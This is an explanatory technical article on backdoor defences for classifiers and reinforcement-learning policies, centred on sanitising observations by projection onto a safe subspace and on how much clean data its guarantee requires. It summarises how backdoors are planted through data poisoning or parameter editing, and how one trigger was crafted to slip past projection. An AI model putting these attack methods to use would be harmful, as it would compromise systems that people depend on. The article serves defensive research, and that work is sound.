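# Clean reference data in backdoor defences: how much a defender needs, and what happens when it is contaminated

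## What is a backdoor, and why do defences start from clean data?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor. Most methods for finding or disabling backdoors compare the suspect model, or the inputs it receives, with data that the defender assumes to be free of triggers. This data is the clean reference, which some papers call a base set or an auxiliary set. It may be a few hundred checked images or a few days of supervised driving.

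### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They gave it a backdoor whose trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. On images without the trigger, the detector's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

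They planted the backdoor by poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. They copied training images, added the square to the signs in the copies, changed the labels to suit the attack and trained the network on the mixture. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the attack worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set. Someone who only supplies some of the data can also poison it, including a stranger whose pictures a developer scrapes from the web.

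An untrusted supplier of whole models has more freedom. Gu and colleagues consider a user who pays a third party to train a network, and another who downloads a trained network and adapts it. To test the second case, they took a backdoored US sign detector and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present, while its counterpart without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Some attacks leave no poisoned data to find. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a defence for control policies, lists a 2025 attack that directly edits the parameters of a trained policy.

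Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because it measures accuracy only on clean images, which the attacker has taken care to preserve. A buyer checks the model on a held-out validation set of such images and accepts it if the score is high enough. In the digit experiments with a single target label, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17% above the honest network's, and sometimes below it. A larger validation set of the same kind would measure that error more precisely but would still miss the backdoor.

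Testing with the trigger present would expose the backdoor at once, but the tester does not know the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that nobody can exhaustively test a neural network. Their road-sign trigger was a patch of 4 × 4 colour pixels. A patch that size has more than 10¹¹⁵ possible patterns, even if its position on the image is known.

### A downloaded driving policy

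Reinforcement learning trains an agent to take a series of actions, each of which affects what comes next. The state describes the situation at a given moment (for a car, perhaps the camera image and speed). The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and the reward is a number the agent receives after each action.

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a user who downloads a driving policy because she cannot afford to train one. The car drives normally until an attacker puts a special sticker somewhere in the camera's view, and then it crashes. This is a backdoor policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) and Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, write it in essentially the same way, as a switch between two policies:

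π_backdoor(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger is present, and π_clean(s) otherwise.

A trigger can also be a sequence of moves by an opponent, as in the games between two simulated bodies that Guo and colleagues study. In the humanoid games, the victim falls over soon after observing the trigger. In the driving case, the trigger changes only what the agent perceives. When the car is in state s, the policy receives s plus the sticker and chooses an action based on that input, but the next state depends on the true s and the chosen action.

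To say how much damage a trigger does, one has to add up rewards over time. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the total it can expect:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E denotes the average over chance and rₜ is the reward at step t. If every reward is 1, the sum comes to 1/(1−γ). This quantity is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter: 10 steps when γ is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99.

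The horizon matters because a backdoor's harm can appear late. In a toy example by Bharti and colleagues, an agent first chooses between left and right. Going left gives no immediate reward but has a long-run value of γ/(1−γ), or 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Going right gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. A single trigger at the first step makes the policy go right. Anyone watching only the immediate reward would think the policy had improved, but its value has dropped from 99 to 1.

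A test drive on a road without stickers doesn't reveal the backdoor, for much the same reason as with the stop sign. In Bharti and colleagues' formal model, the backdoor policy matches an optimal policy in every state reached during clean driving, and the attacker hides the bad actions in other states.

### Directions in which clean states vary

To use that difference, a defender needs to describe the range of clean states. The simplest tools for this come from linear algebra. If a state is a list of D numbers, it is a point in D-dimensional space. For example, with D = 2, a defender might record four clean states: (2, 0.1), (2, −0.1), (−2, 0.1) and (−2, −0.1). These points lie almost on a horizontal line.

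```
  3 |                          x   triggered state (2, 3.1)
    |                          |
  2 |                          |
    |                          |   projection
  1 |                          |
    |                          v
  0 |    o---------------------o   clean states, near (-2, 0) and (2, 0)
        -2          0          2
```

The variance along a direction measures how spread out the points are along it, as the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 4 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. The covariance matrix is a table that holds the variance of each coordinate and, for each pair of coordinates, a number that is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In this example that number is zero. The table is enough to compute the variance along any direction, including slanted ones. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular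 directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. In a tilted cloud of points, the first eigenvector, the direction of most variance, would run along the tilt.

Projecting a point onto a line moves it to the nearest point on that line. Suppose a trigger moves the state (2, 0.1) to (2, 3.1). Projecting onto the horizontal axis sends both points to (2, 0), which removes the trigger's effect. It also removes the 0.1, which was a real feature of the clean state. The method depends on the trigger pushing in a direction where clean states hardly vary, because projection wouldn't remove a horizontal push.

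Real states have many more coordinates. In the version of the Atari game Breakout that Bharti and colleagues use, a state is four screen images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The defender then keeps the d directions in which the clean data varies most, which together span the safe subspace. Before the policy acts, the defender projects every observation onto this subspace, a step called sanitisation.

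### What defenders do with a clean reference

One way to describe normal inputs is to estimate a safe subspace. Bharti and colleagues suggest that the user drive the car for a few days in an enclosed facility, which gives the defender trusted episodes for recording what normal states look like. Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea inside an image classifier, using a filter that measures how strongly an input activates the neurons they have linked to the backdoor. They set the alarm threshold using inputs known to be clean. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in four models with poisoned training data. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in two face-recognition models whose attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons.

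A defender can also describe normal actions instead of normal inputs. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, report that backdoors shift the distribution of a policy's actions, leaving traces in its tails even when no trigger is present. They use this shift to suppress suspect actions as the policy runs. Detecting the shift presumably still requires some idea of how the actions of a policy without a backdoor are distributed.

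Clean data also lets a defender reconstruct the trigger. For each label, Wang and colleagues' method searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images from other classes. A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose entries between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern covers each pixel, so that an image x becomes (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The search minimises the classification error with respect to the chosen label plus a penalty on the size of m. A label with a backdoor stands out because the attacker has already built a shortcut to it, so it needs a much smaller patch than the others. The search needs clean images because the model may already assign the attacker's label to an image that carries the real trigger, even without a patch. The computation required grows with the number of labels, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks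 and Possible Defences* (2021) notes.

Guo and colleagues study backdoors in competitive games, where there are no labels to inspect and the defender needs an environment to experiment in more than a dataset. They train an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. The opponent acts for a set number of steps and then stands still for 50 more, while the defender checks whether the suspect agent has collapsed. Action sequences that cause a collapse serve as a substitute for the real trigger.

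A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can retrain the model to stop responding to it. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training data for their road-sign model, put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and retrained the model for one pass over the data. The attack success rate fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, while accuracy on clean images dropped from 96.51% to 92.91%. Retraining on clean images alone left the attack success rate at 95.69%.

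Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why retraining on clean data can do little against a backdoor. If the backdoor sits in neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, training on clean examples does little to change those neurons' weights. They therefore use the clean data twice, first to find the dormant neurons, which they remove, and then to retrain the network. On a speech recogniser, retraining alone cut the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, while pruning followed by retraining cut it to 2%. But retraining alone cut the success rate from 100% to zero on their face recogniser, and it also worked well on the two face models where Wang and colleagues' filter had struggled.

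The remaining use of clean data is to train a detector of backdoored models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, start from a clean set 2% of the size of the suspect model's training set. They use it to train many small models, some clean and some with backdoors they plant themselves, and then train a second-level classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs on ten queries. Across their tasks, the detector reached an average AUC of 97%. (AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 50%.) *PolicyGuard* builds its detector of triggered behaviour from recorded runs of clean and backdoored policies. It takes the clean policies from official repositories, so the defender has to trust whoever maintains those repositories.

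Some defences need no clean reference data, but they have other requirements or limitations. Xu and colleagues compare six earlier methods. Two need no clean data but require access to the suspect model's training set, which someone who downloads a model rarely has. A third, DeepInspect, needs neither, but cannot handle models with only two classes or backdoors that send each class to a different wrong label.

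### What "clean" assumes

One assumption is that the reference data contains no triggers or poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues assume that the user holds a validation set the attacker cannot touch, and Bharti and colleagues assume an environment where nobody can inject a trigger. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) object that much of the literature takes such a set for granted, even though developers increasingly train on data entirely from untrusted sources. They find that several popular defences fail when even a small share of the set is poisoned.

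The word "clean" also implies that the reference data represents deployment, but data can be free of poisoned examples and still be unrepresentative. Liu and colleagues assume that the validation data comes from the same distribution as the training data. If a defender's road-sign images were all taken in daytime, neurons that respond only to signs at night would look as dormant as backdoor neurons, and pruning could remove both. Similarly, if a driver makes her calibration run in dry weather, the safe subspace may leave out the directions in which rain changes the camera image.

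The two requirements can conflict. An enclosed facility keeps strangers' stickers out of view, but also most of the traffic, weather and roadside clutter that the car will meet later. Recording on public roads would capture more of that variety, but an attacker can put up stickers there.

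## How can clean interactions be used to remove a trigger?

When the driver tests her downloaded policy in an enclosed facility, she collects camera images that contain no stickers. Bharti and colleagues use these images to build a filter that projects every later image onto the safe subspace, then passes it to the unmodified policy.

### The algorithm

The defender does the following:

1. Run the suspect policy for n episodes in an environment where nobody can inject a trigger, and take one state from each episode.
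2. Compute the covariance matrix of these states, Σₙ = (1/n)(s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ), where sⱼsⱼᵀ is the table of products of every pair of coordinates of state j.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Σₙ and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first.
4. Keep the top d eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d and form the projection matrix P̂ = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_d u_dᵀ.
5. During deployment, replace every observation s with P̂s before the policy sees it.

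Multiplying s by P̂ measures how far s extends along each kept direction and rebuilds the state from those d measurements alone.

The calibration run uses the suspect policy itself because the safe subspace has to cover the states this policy visits. Without a trigger, the policy drives well, so it visits the states a good driver would. The defender takes only one state per episode because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the theory requires independent samples. Bharti and colleagues found that using roughly twice as many correlated states also worked in practice.

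The formula in step 2 gives the covariance only if clean states average to zero, which Bharti and colleagues assume to keep the analysis simple. For real data, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, subtract the average clean state, project, then add the average back. They apply this to third-party programs that control mobile-phone networks. The state there is 160 numbers: eight measurements, such as download rate and signal strength, at each of 20 time steps. Since they rescale every number to the same variance, no single coordinate varies less than the others. The directions with little variance are combinations that rarely occur, perhaps a download rate that rises while signal quality falls.

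### An example with three axes

Suppose clean states have three coordinates that vary independently around zero, with variances 4, 1 and 0.01. The eigenvectors are then the three axes. With d = 2, the safe subspace is the plane of the first two axes, and projection sets the third coordinate to zero. The car is in state (2, −1, 0.1) and the attacker adds the trigger (0, 0, 5).

| | Observation | After projection | Part removed |
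|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger | (2, −1, 0.1) | (2, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| With trigger | (2, −1, 5.1) | (2, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 5.1) |

The policy receives the same input in both rows, so the trigger cannot change its action. The 0.1 is also lost. A trigger of (3, 0, 5) would have left (5, −1, 0), which still includes the 3 from the trigger.

The length of the removed part, 0.1 or 5.1 here, can also be used as an alarm. Uddin and colleagues record this length for the clean states and raise an alert when the length for a new observation exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean lengths.

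Subtracting the mean matters because it can change which axes the defender keeps. Suppose the third coordinate had a mean of 7 instead of 0, still with a variance of 0.01. Its average square would be 49.01, well above the 4 and 1 on the other axes. A defender who skipped the subtraction would keep the first and third axes, let the whole trigger through and erase the second coordinate.

Choosing d also takes care, because keeping too few directions deletes information that the policy needs, while keeping too many lets triggers in. The theory assumes d is known, but in practice Bharti and colleagues compare the variance of successive directions on a logarithmic scale and cut just before the first big drop. In the example, the variance falls by a factor of 4 and then by a factor of 100, so they would keep two directions. However, the numerical threshold they used for their Atari games, an eigenvalue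 of at least 10⁻¹⁰, would keep all three directions here and remove nothing.

Uddin and colleagues instead cut at the largest difference between successive singular values. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so here they are proportional to 2, 1 and 0.1. The largest difference is between 2 and 1, so this rule would discard the second coordinate along with the trigger. A defender who copies a rule from one system to another could therefore end up with no protection or a damaged policy.

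### What the attacker may not do

Bharti and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the sanitised policy facing triggers does nearly as well as the best policy does without them. The most important assumption is that triggers lie only in the discarded directions. The attacker adds a vector f to what the agent perceives, and f must be perpendicular to every direction in the true safe subspace. Within that limit, f can depend on the whole history of states, so the attacker can wait for the worst moment and use a different trigger each time.

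This assumption rules out any trigger made from ordinary variation, such as a shift along the first or second axis in the example. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, call this a strong limitation on the attacker, and they got a trigger past the projection by making it resemble a normal part of the game. The assumption also excludes games in which an opponent's moves are the trigger, because the victim sees a state that really occurred and nobody has tampered with the observation. *PolicyGuard* therefore classes the method as a defence only against triggers added to observations.

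The policy must also be Lipschitz, which means that its action probabilities cannot change faster than some fixed rate L as the state changes:

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖₂

The left side adds up the differences in probability over all actions, and the right side is L times the distance between the two states. The inequality rules out a policy that reverses its decision because of an imperceptible change. If the policy switches from certainly choosing left to certainly choosing right, the sum is 2, so a trigger that causes this switch must have length at least 2/L. In the example, the trigger of length 5 can fully reverse an action only if L is at least 0.4.

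The same condition limits how much the filter can change the car's ordinary driving. Projection moves the clean state (2, −1, 0.1) to (2, −1, 0), which the policy may never have encountered. If L is 0.4, the action probabilities change by at most 0.04 in total. Without such a limit, the policy could drive well in one of these states and crash in the other.

Bharti and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because policies are usually neural networks trained by gradient descent, which tend to be smooth. This reasoning is weaker when the attacker trains the policy, since nothing stops the attacker from making L large. A policy that always takes its top-scoring action does not satisfy the condition for any L, because its probabilities jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two actions. Uddin and colleagues' experiments use a type of agent that normally chooses this way. If theirs does,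 the guarantee they quote does not strictly apply to it.

A further assumption is that, at every step, the triggered observation the agent perceives has an average length of at most B. The attacker can still inject a very large observation occasionally, since one of length 1,000 that appears in one run out of 200 adds only 5 to the average. Size matters because the defender estimates the safe subspace from finitely many states, which leaves the estimate slightly tilted. With the exact subspace, projection would remove a perpendicular vector of any length. If the first estimated direction leans 2° towards the third axis, about 0.17 of the trigger's 5 units remains along that direction after projection, and a trigger a hundred times larger would leave about 17.

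Finally, the backdoor policy must match an optimal policy on every state that can occur in clean driving. The theorem does not cover an attacker who sabotages ordinary behaviour, for example by making the car always brake slightly late, and no projection would correct that fault. If the policy is merely mediocre, the argument still works with the policy's own clean value in place of the optimal value, but the defender recovers only a mediocre policy.

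The theorem also requires an environment where clean states stay within a fixed distance of zero in the discarded directions and extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. The distance limit leaves an empty region outside the clean states, where the attacker hides the bad actions.

### How one triggered step ruins the return

The toy problem from Bharti and colleagues, in which one trigger cut an agent's value from 99 to 1, illustrates this empty region. Each state is a point in a plane, and all clean states lie on the horizontal axis.

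```
                    B        never reached in clean runs;
                    ^        here the policy goes right
                    |
                    |  trigger
                    |
   left end <------ F ------> G
   reward 0,                  reward 1,
   then 1 per step            then nothing
```

The agent starts at F, where going left is worth γ/(1−γ) in total and going right is worth 1. The backdoor policy goes left at F, which is optimal when γ is above one half. It goes right at B, which is far enough above F that the Lipschitz condition allows the opposite choice.

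At the first step, the attacker shifts the perceived state from F up to B, and the policy goes right. The true state is still F, so the agent lands in G. The attacker needs no second trigger because the agent can no longer reach the future rewards. How much reward the agent loses depends on the horizon. With γ = 0.5, both routes are worth 1, so the attack does no harm. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 1 instead of 9.

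The defender sees no vertical variation during the calibration run, so she keeps only the horizontal axis. Projecting B onto this axis gives F, and the policy goes left. The projection leaves clean states unchanged because they have no vertical component.

### Splitting the loss

Outside the toy problem, sanitisation usually costs something, and the proof separates the possible causes. Let V(π) be the value of a policy in the clean environment and V_f(π) its value when the attacker uses trigger function f. Let π be the downloaded policy, π_P the same policy acting on observations projected onto the true safe subspace, and π_P̂ the policy the defender actually runs, with the estimated subspace. Since π is optimal on clean states, the best possible value V* equals V(π), and the loss is

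V* − V_f(π_P̂) = [V(π) − V(π_P)] + [V(π_P) − V_f(π_P)] + [V_f(π_P) − V_f(π_P̂)]

The intermediate values cancel, so the equation holds for any choice of policies. The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the harm a trigger does to a perfectly calibrated defence, and the estimation error.

The middle bracket is zero. Projection is linear, so projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections:

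P(s + f) = Ps + Pf = Ps

The last step uses the assumption that f is perpendicular to the safe subspace, which makes Pf zero. So in every state, π_P has the same action probabilities with or without the trigger. The next state and the reward depend only on the true state and the action, so whole episodes also have the same probabilities, and the two values are equal. This holds for any timing of the trigger, since Pf is zero at every step.

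The approximation error comes from deleting real information, such as the 0.1 in the three-axis example. Bharti and colleagues bound it by multiplying three quantities. The policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the distance that projection moves a state, and the typical distance is the square root of the summed variances of the discarded directions. A changed action can cost at most 1/(1−γ) in later rewards, because each reward is at most 1. And the policy can make such a change at every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). Together:

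approximation error ≤ L/(1−γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D)

where λ_{d+1} to λ_D are the discarded variances. In the example the square root is 0.1. Take L = 0.4, the smallest value that lets the trigger reverse an action. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 4, out of a maximum possible value of 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 400, while the maximum is only 100, so the bound says nothing. It is a worst case, in which every slight change in the probabilities does as much long-term damage as possible, and the actual loss may be far smaller. It vanishes if clean states do not vary at all in the discarded directions. That was so in one of the Atari experiments, where the attacker wrote the trigger into a byte of game memory that is always zero in normal play.

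The tilt causes the estimation error, which is at most BL/(1−γ)² times the size of the difference between P and P̂. The error shrinks as the defender collects more clean states, at a rate given in the theorem.

Scores published by Yu and colleagues separate these causes fairly well. In the Atari game Breakout, their backdoored policy averaged 445 points without triggers and 33 with them. After they added the projection, it averaged 212 without triggers and 221 with them. The trigger now had almost no effect, as the zero in the middle predicts, but the projection itself had cut the score without triggers by more than half. In Seaquest, the policy with the projection averaged 902 without triggers and 825 with them, compared with 1,663 for the original policy without triggers. The Space Invaders results, 282 without triggers and 429 with them, fit less well, though scores in that game varied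 widely between episodes.

Yu and colleagues blame the loss on projecting every input, including the clean ones. Too little calibration data may also contribute. In their timing test they gave the method only ten episodes, and if they used equally few when measuring the scores, the estimated subspace was probably poor. Bharti and colleagues recovered the full clean score in their Breakout experiment with a larger calibration set.

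### Why the defender need not retrain the policy or know the trigger

The defender can compute the matrix P̂ from the states in the calibration run alone, without the policy's weights, the rewards or any guess about the trigger. She also doesn't have to change the policy, because the filter works on its input. The method therefore suits the case Uddin and colleagues have in mind, in which a network operator buys a control program as a sealed file and can neither inspect nor retrain it.

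The defender does not need to know the trigger, because a single projection cancels every vector in the discarded directions. Methods that reconstruct a trigger have to search for a particular pattern, and may find the wrong one or miss a second trigger. Projection avoids this search by assuming that triggers lie in the discarded directions. The defender can therefore use it without knowing whether the policy has a backdoor, though the basic method does not detect whether one exists.

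Input cleaning was used on image classifiers before it was used on policies. *Neural Trojans* (2017) describes a filter built from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained it on 60,000 legitimate images. On 1,016 images meant to set off the hidden behaviour, the backdoored classifiers behind the filter gave the same answer as a clean one 96.8% of the time. Their average accuracy on legitimate images fell by 2.36 percentage points. Bharti and colleagues consider this the closest method to their own, since projection onto the top eigenvectors is a special case of an autoencoder. They add a guarantee, which covers long-term return instead of single answers.

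A defender can use test episodes without triggers instead of access to the policy. *Plan2Cleanse* compares nine defences by what they require. Three work without the model's parameters, and only one of these, the projection method, needs clean data.

Avoiding retraining does not always save computing time. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of D³ operations once, and each projection takes about D², which is roughly 800 million for a single Breakout observation. Yu and colleagues measured 2.2 hours for the projection method, including 1,000 episodes of play that took under 14 minutes without a defence. SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy, took 6.75 hours, but BIRD, which also does both, took only 1.3. Vyas and colleagues report that the sanitisation algorithm ran for several days, longer than it had taken to train the agent, which would make it impractical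 for a user who lacks the resources to train a policy. Projection takes much less computation when the state is small. Uddin and colleagues use a state of 160 numbers and keep 20 directions, so they need only about 6,400 multiplications per step.

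## How many clean interactions does the proven guarantee require?

Theorem 4 of Bharti and colleagues gives a number of clean states that is enough to keep the estimation error, the loss caused by a tilted safe subspace, below any level the defender chooses. For a state of 32 numbers and a discount factor of 0.99, that number exceeds three billion even if every other quantity in the formula equals 1.

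### The theorem

Suppose triggers lie only in the discarded directions, the policy is Lipschitz and the theorem's other assumptions hold. If the defender collects

n ≥ C · d · B² L² K⁴ ‖Σ‖² · (D + log(2/δ)) / (δ*² (1−γ)⁴ ε²)

clean states, then with probability at least 1 − δ

V* − V_f(π_P̂) ≤ L/(1−γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

The left side of the second line is the value the sanitised policy loses when it faces triggers. On the right, the first term is the approximation error and ε is the estimation error.

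| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of clean states, each from a separate episode |
| C | a fixed constant, for which the proof gives no value |
| D | how many numbers make up a state |
| d | how many directions the safe subspace keeps |
| B | upper limit on the average length of a triggered observation |
| L | Lipschitz constant: how fast action probabilities can change with the state |
| K | how heavy the tails of the clean states are |
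| ‖Σ‖ | variance of clean states along their strongest direction |
| λᵢ | variance along the i-th strongest direction |
| δ* | eigengap, λ_d − λ_{d+1} |
| γ | discount factor |
| ε | estimation error the defender will accept, in units of value |
| δ | probability that an unlucky calibration run breaks the guarantee |

K is defined using the coordinate X of a clean state along a given direction. For each direction, c is the smallest number for which the average of exp(X²/c²) is at most 2. K is a number such that, in every direction, c is at most K times the standard deviation of X. For a bell curve, K is about 1.63, so K⁴ is about 7. Rare events increase K quickly. If a coordinate is 0 in 999 states out of 1,000 and equally likely to be +1 or −1 in the remaining one, K is about 12 and K⁴ is about 21,000.

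The paper's abstract shortens the requirement to D/((1−γ)⁴ε²), and Uddin and colleagues add back only the eigengap. These shorter forms are fine for describing how the requirement grows with D or the horizon, but not for working out how much data a defender should collect. The full formula gives the same requirement whatever units the states are measured in. If every state vector becomes ten times longer, B² rises by a factor of 100, L² falls by a factor of 100, and ‖Σ‖² and δ*² both rise by a factor of 10,000. Without ‖Σ‖², the requirement would appear to fall 10,000-fold.

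### Why the dimension appears

The defender's covariance matrix Σₙ is an average over n states, so its error along any one direction shrinks like 1/√n. She needs the error to be small along every direction at once, and there are infinitely many. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, outline the standard way round this, which is to check a finite grid of directions. In D dimensions, a grid of at most 9ᴰ directions is fine enough. The chance of a large error along any one of them falls exponentially with n. To keep the sum of 9ᴰ such chances below δ, n has to grow in proportion to D plus a multiple of log(1/δ). The resulting bound is

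‖Σₙ − Σ‖ ≤ C K² ‖Σ‖ · √((D + log(2/δ))/n)

where the left side is the largest error in the variance along any direction. The complete inequality has a second term, proportional to (D + log(2/δ))/n. Bharti and colleagues drop it by assuming that n is much larger than D, which leaves out small calibration runs such as the 8 states of 160 numbers that sufficed in one of Uddin and colleagues' tests.

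Extra confidence requires relatively few additional clean interactions because δ appears only inside a logarithm. With D = 32, reducing the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million raises n by about 30%.

### Why the eigengap and d appear

An error in the covariance matrix tilts the estimated subspace more when the kept and discarded directions have similar variances. Suppose the weakest kept direction has variance 1 and the strongest discarded one has variance 0.01. If the defender wrongly measures a covariance of 0.05 between them, her estimate of the kept direction tilts by 2.9°. If the discarded direction had variance 0.9, the same error would tilt her estimate by 22.5°, because it is harder to tell which direction is stronger when their variances are nearly equal.

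Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove the inequality that turns this into a factor. With Bharti and colleagues' conversion from angles to projection matrices, it reads

‖P − P̂‖ ≤ (2√2 · √d / δ*) · ‖Σₙ − Σ‖

Two d-dimensional subspaces have d angles between them, and this version of the theorem bounds the square root of the sum of their squared sines, which is where the √d comes from. In the example with variances 1 and 0.01, the theorem allows a sine of up to 0.10, and the actual sine is 0.05.

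### Why the horizon appears to the fourth power

The last part of the proof bounds the reward lost because of the tilt. At each step, using P̂ instead of P changes the action probabilities by at most BL‖P − P̂‖ on average.

Bharti and colleagues then use the performance difference lemma, which writes the gap in value between two policies as a sum over time steps. Each term compares their actions at one step and assumes that the second policy makes all later choices. As in the approximation error, one factor of 1/(1−γ) covers the later reward at stake and another covers the number of steps:

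estimation error ≤ B L/(1−γ)² · ‖P − P̂‖

Substituting the two earlier inequalities gives an error proportional to 1/√n. To keep this error at or below ε, the defender squares both sides and solves for n. This turns (1−γ)⁻² into (1−γ)⁻⁴, √d into d and K² into K⁴, and squares B, L, ‖Σ‖, the eigengap and ε. D was under a square root, so n grows only linearly with it.

### What the formula gives in numbers

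Bharti and colleagues give no numerical examples, so the figures here are calculated from their formula. Doubling the effective horizon multiplies n by 2⁴ = 16. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from 10 steps to 100 and multiplies n by 10,000. Halving the eigengap or the accepted error multiplies n by 4.

The next table uses D = 32, the size of the state in their Boxing experiment, leaves out the small logarithmic term and sets every other constant to 1.

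| γ | Effective horizon | n for ε = 1 | n for ε = 1% of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 320,000 | 32 million |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.1 million | 128 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 trillion | 320 billion |

The last column grows more slowly because the target loosens as the horizon lengthens. An error of 1 is 10% of the maximum value, 1/(1−γ), when γ is 0.9 but only 1% when γ is 0.99, so a fixed ε quietly demands more relative precision at longer horizons. If the defender instead accepts a fixed share η of the maximum, then ε = η/(1−γ), and the horizon part of the formula becomes

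1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) = 1/((1−γ)²η²)

Doubling the horizon then multiplies n by 4. This seems the fairer comparison for most users, though 3.2 billion states is too many to collect either way.

Setting the constants to 1 also understates n. A trigger that fully reverses an action has length at least 2/L, so doing this at every step requires BL to be about 2 or more, which alone multiplies n by 4. The earlier example, with three coordinates of variances 4, 1 and 0.01, two kept directions and a trigger of length 5, allows a complete calculation. If clean states follow a bell curve, with L = 0.4 and γ = 0.9 as before, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, then ‖Σ‖ is 4, the eigengap is 0.99 and B is about 5.5. The formula then requires about 75 million states, times the unknown C, to estimate a plane in three-dimensional space. The approximation error adds up to 4 on top of ε, so the defender would be guaranteed a loss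 of no more than 5 out of a maximum of 10.

### Why environment steps exceed n

The theorem counts independent draws from the discounted state distribution, which weights the state at step t by (1−γ)γᵗ. To make one draw, the defender starts an episode, stops after each step with probability 1−γ, and keeps the state where she stopped. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that each draw takes 1/(1−γ) simulator calls on average.

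She can't save steps by keeping several states from one episode, because they would not be independent. *A Tale of Sampling and Estimation in Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends being able to reset the system to a fresh starting state when estimating averages under this distribution. A simulator can reset instantly, but someone has to drive a real car back to the start.

The number of environment steps therefore grows with the fifth power of the effective horizon for a fixed ε, or the third power for a fixed share of the maximum value. In the example with 3.2 billion states, the defender needs about 320 billion steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have to drive for about a thousand years to collect them. Three days of non-stop driving, which is nearer to what Bharti and colleagues suggest, would supply about 26,000 independent states. For that many states,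 the same formula gives an estimation error ε of up to 350, when the maximum value is 100.

### When more data cannot help

No amount of clean data reduces the approximation error. A bound on the loss says nothing once it reaches the maximum value, 1/(1−γ). The approximation term alone gets there when

L · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) ≥ 1 − γ

In the three-coordinate example, the left side is 0.04, so the guarantee is empty for effective horizons of 25 steps or more. If the best policy earns less than the maximum, the guarantee becomes empty at shorter horizons.

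Uddin and colleagues' telephone-network data show how strict this condition is. They use γ = 0.99 and report that the discarded "energy" falls from 42.5 when they keep 4 of 160 directions to 0.69 when they keep 80. If this energy is the summed variance in the theorem, L has to be below about 0.012 even with 80 directions. Since they scale each coordinate to variance 1, a typical state has length √160, or about 12.6, and two typical states pointing opposite ways are about 25 apart. With L = 0.012, moving from one to the other could shift only about 15 percentage points of probability between the policy's two actions. Such a policy would hardly respond to the network, so the guarantee doesn't cover any policy an operator would want. The projection can still work without the guarantee, and it restored the full return in their tests with triggers confined to the discarded directions.

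Keeping more directions shrinks the approximation error, but the eigengap may be smaller further down the list of variances. For the same kind of projection, *Non-asymptotic upper bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA* (2016) reports that, under broad conditions, the error from estimating the directions is negligible next to the error from reducing the dimension. But that result is about reconstructing clean data. Clean states extend only a little way into the discarded directions, so a tilt in the estimate barely affects them. The same tilt causes a large error when a trigger extends far into the discarded directions.

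### How loose the bound is

Theorem 4 gives n as an upper bound on the number of states needed, so far fewer might be enough. Several factors in the bound are larger than necessary.

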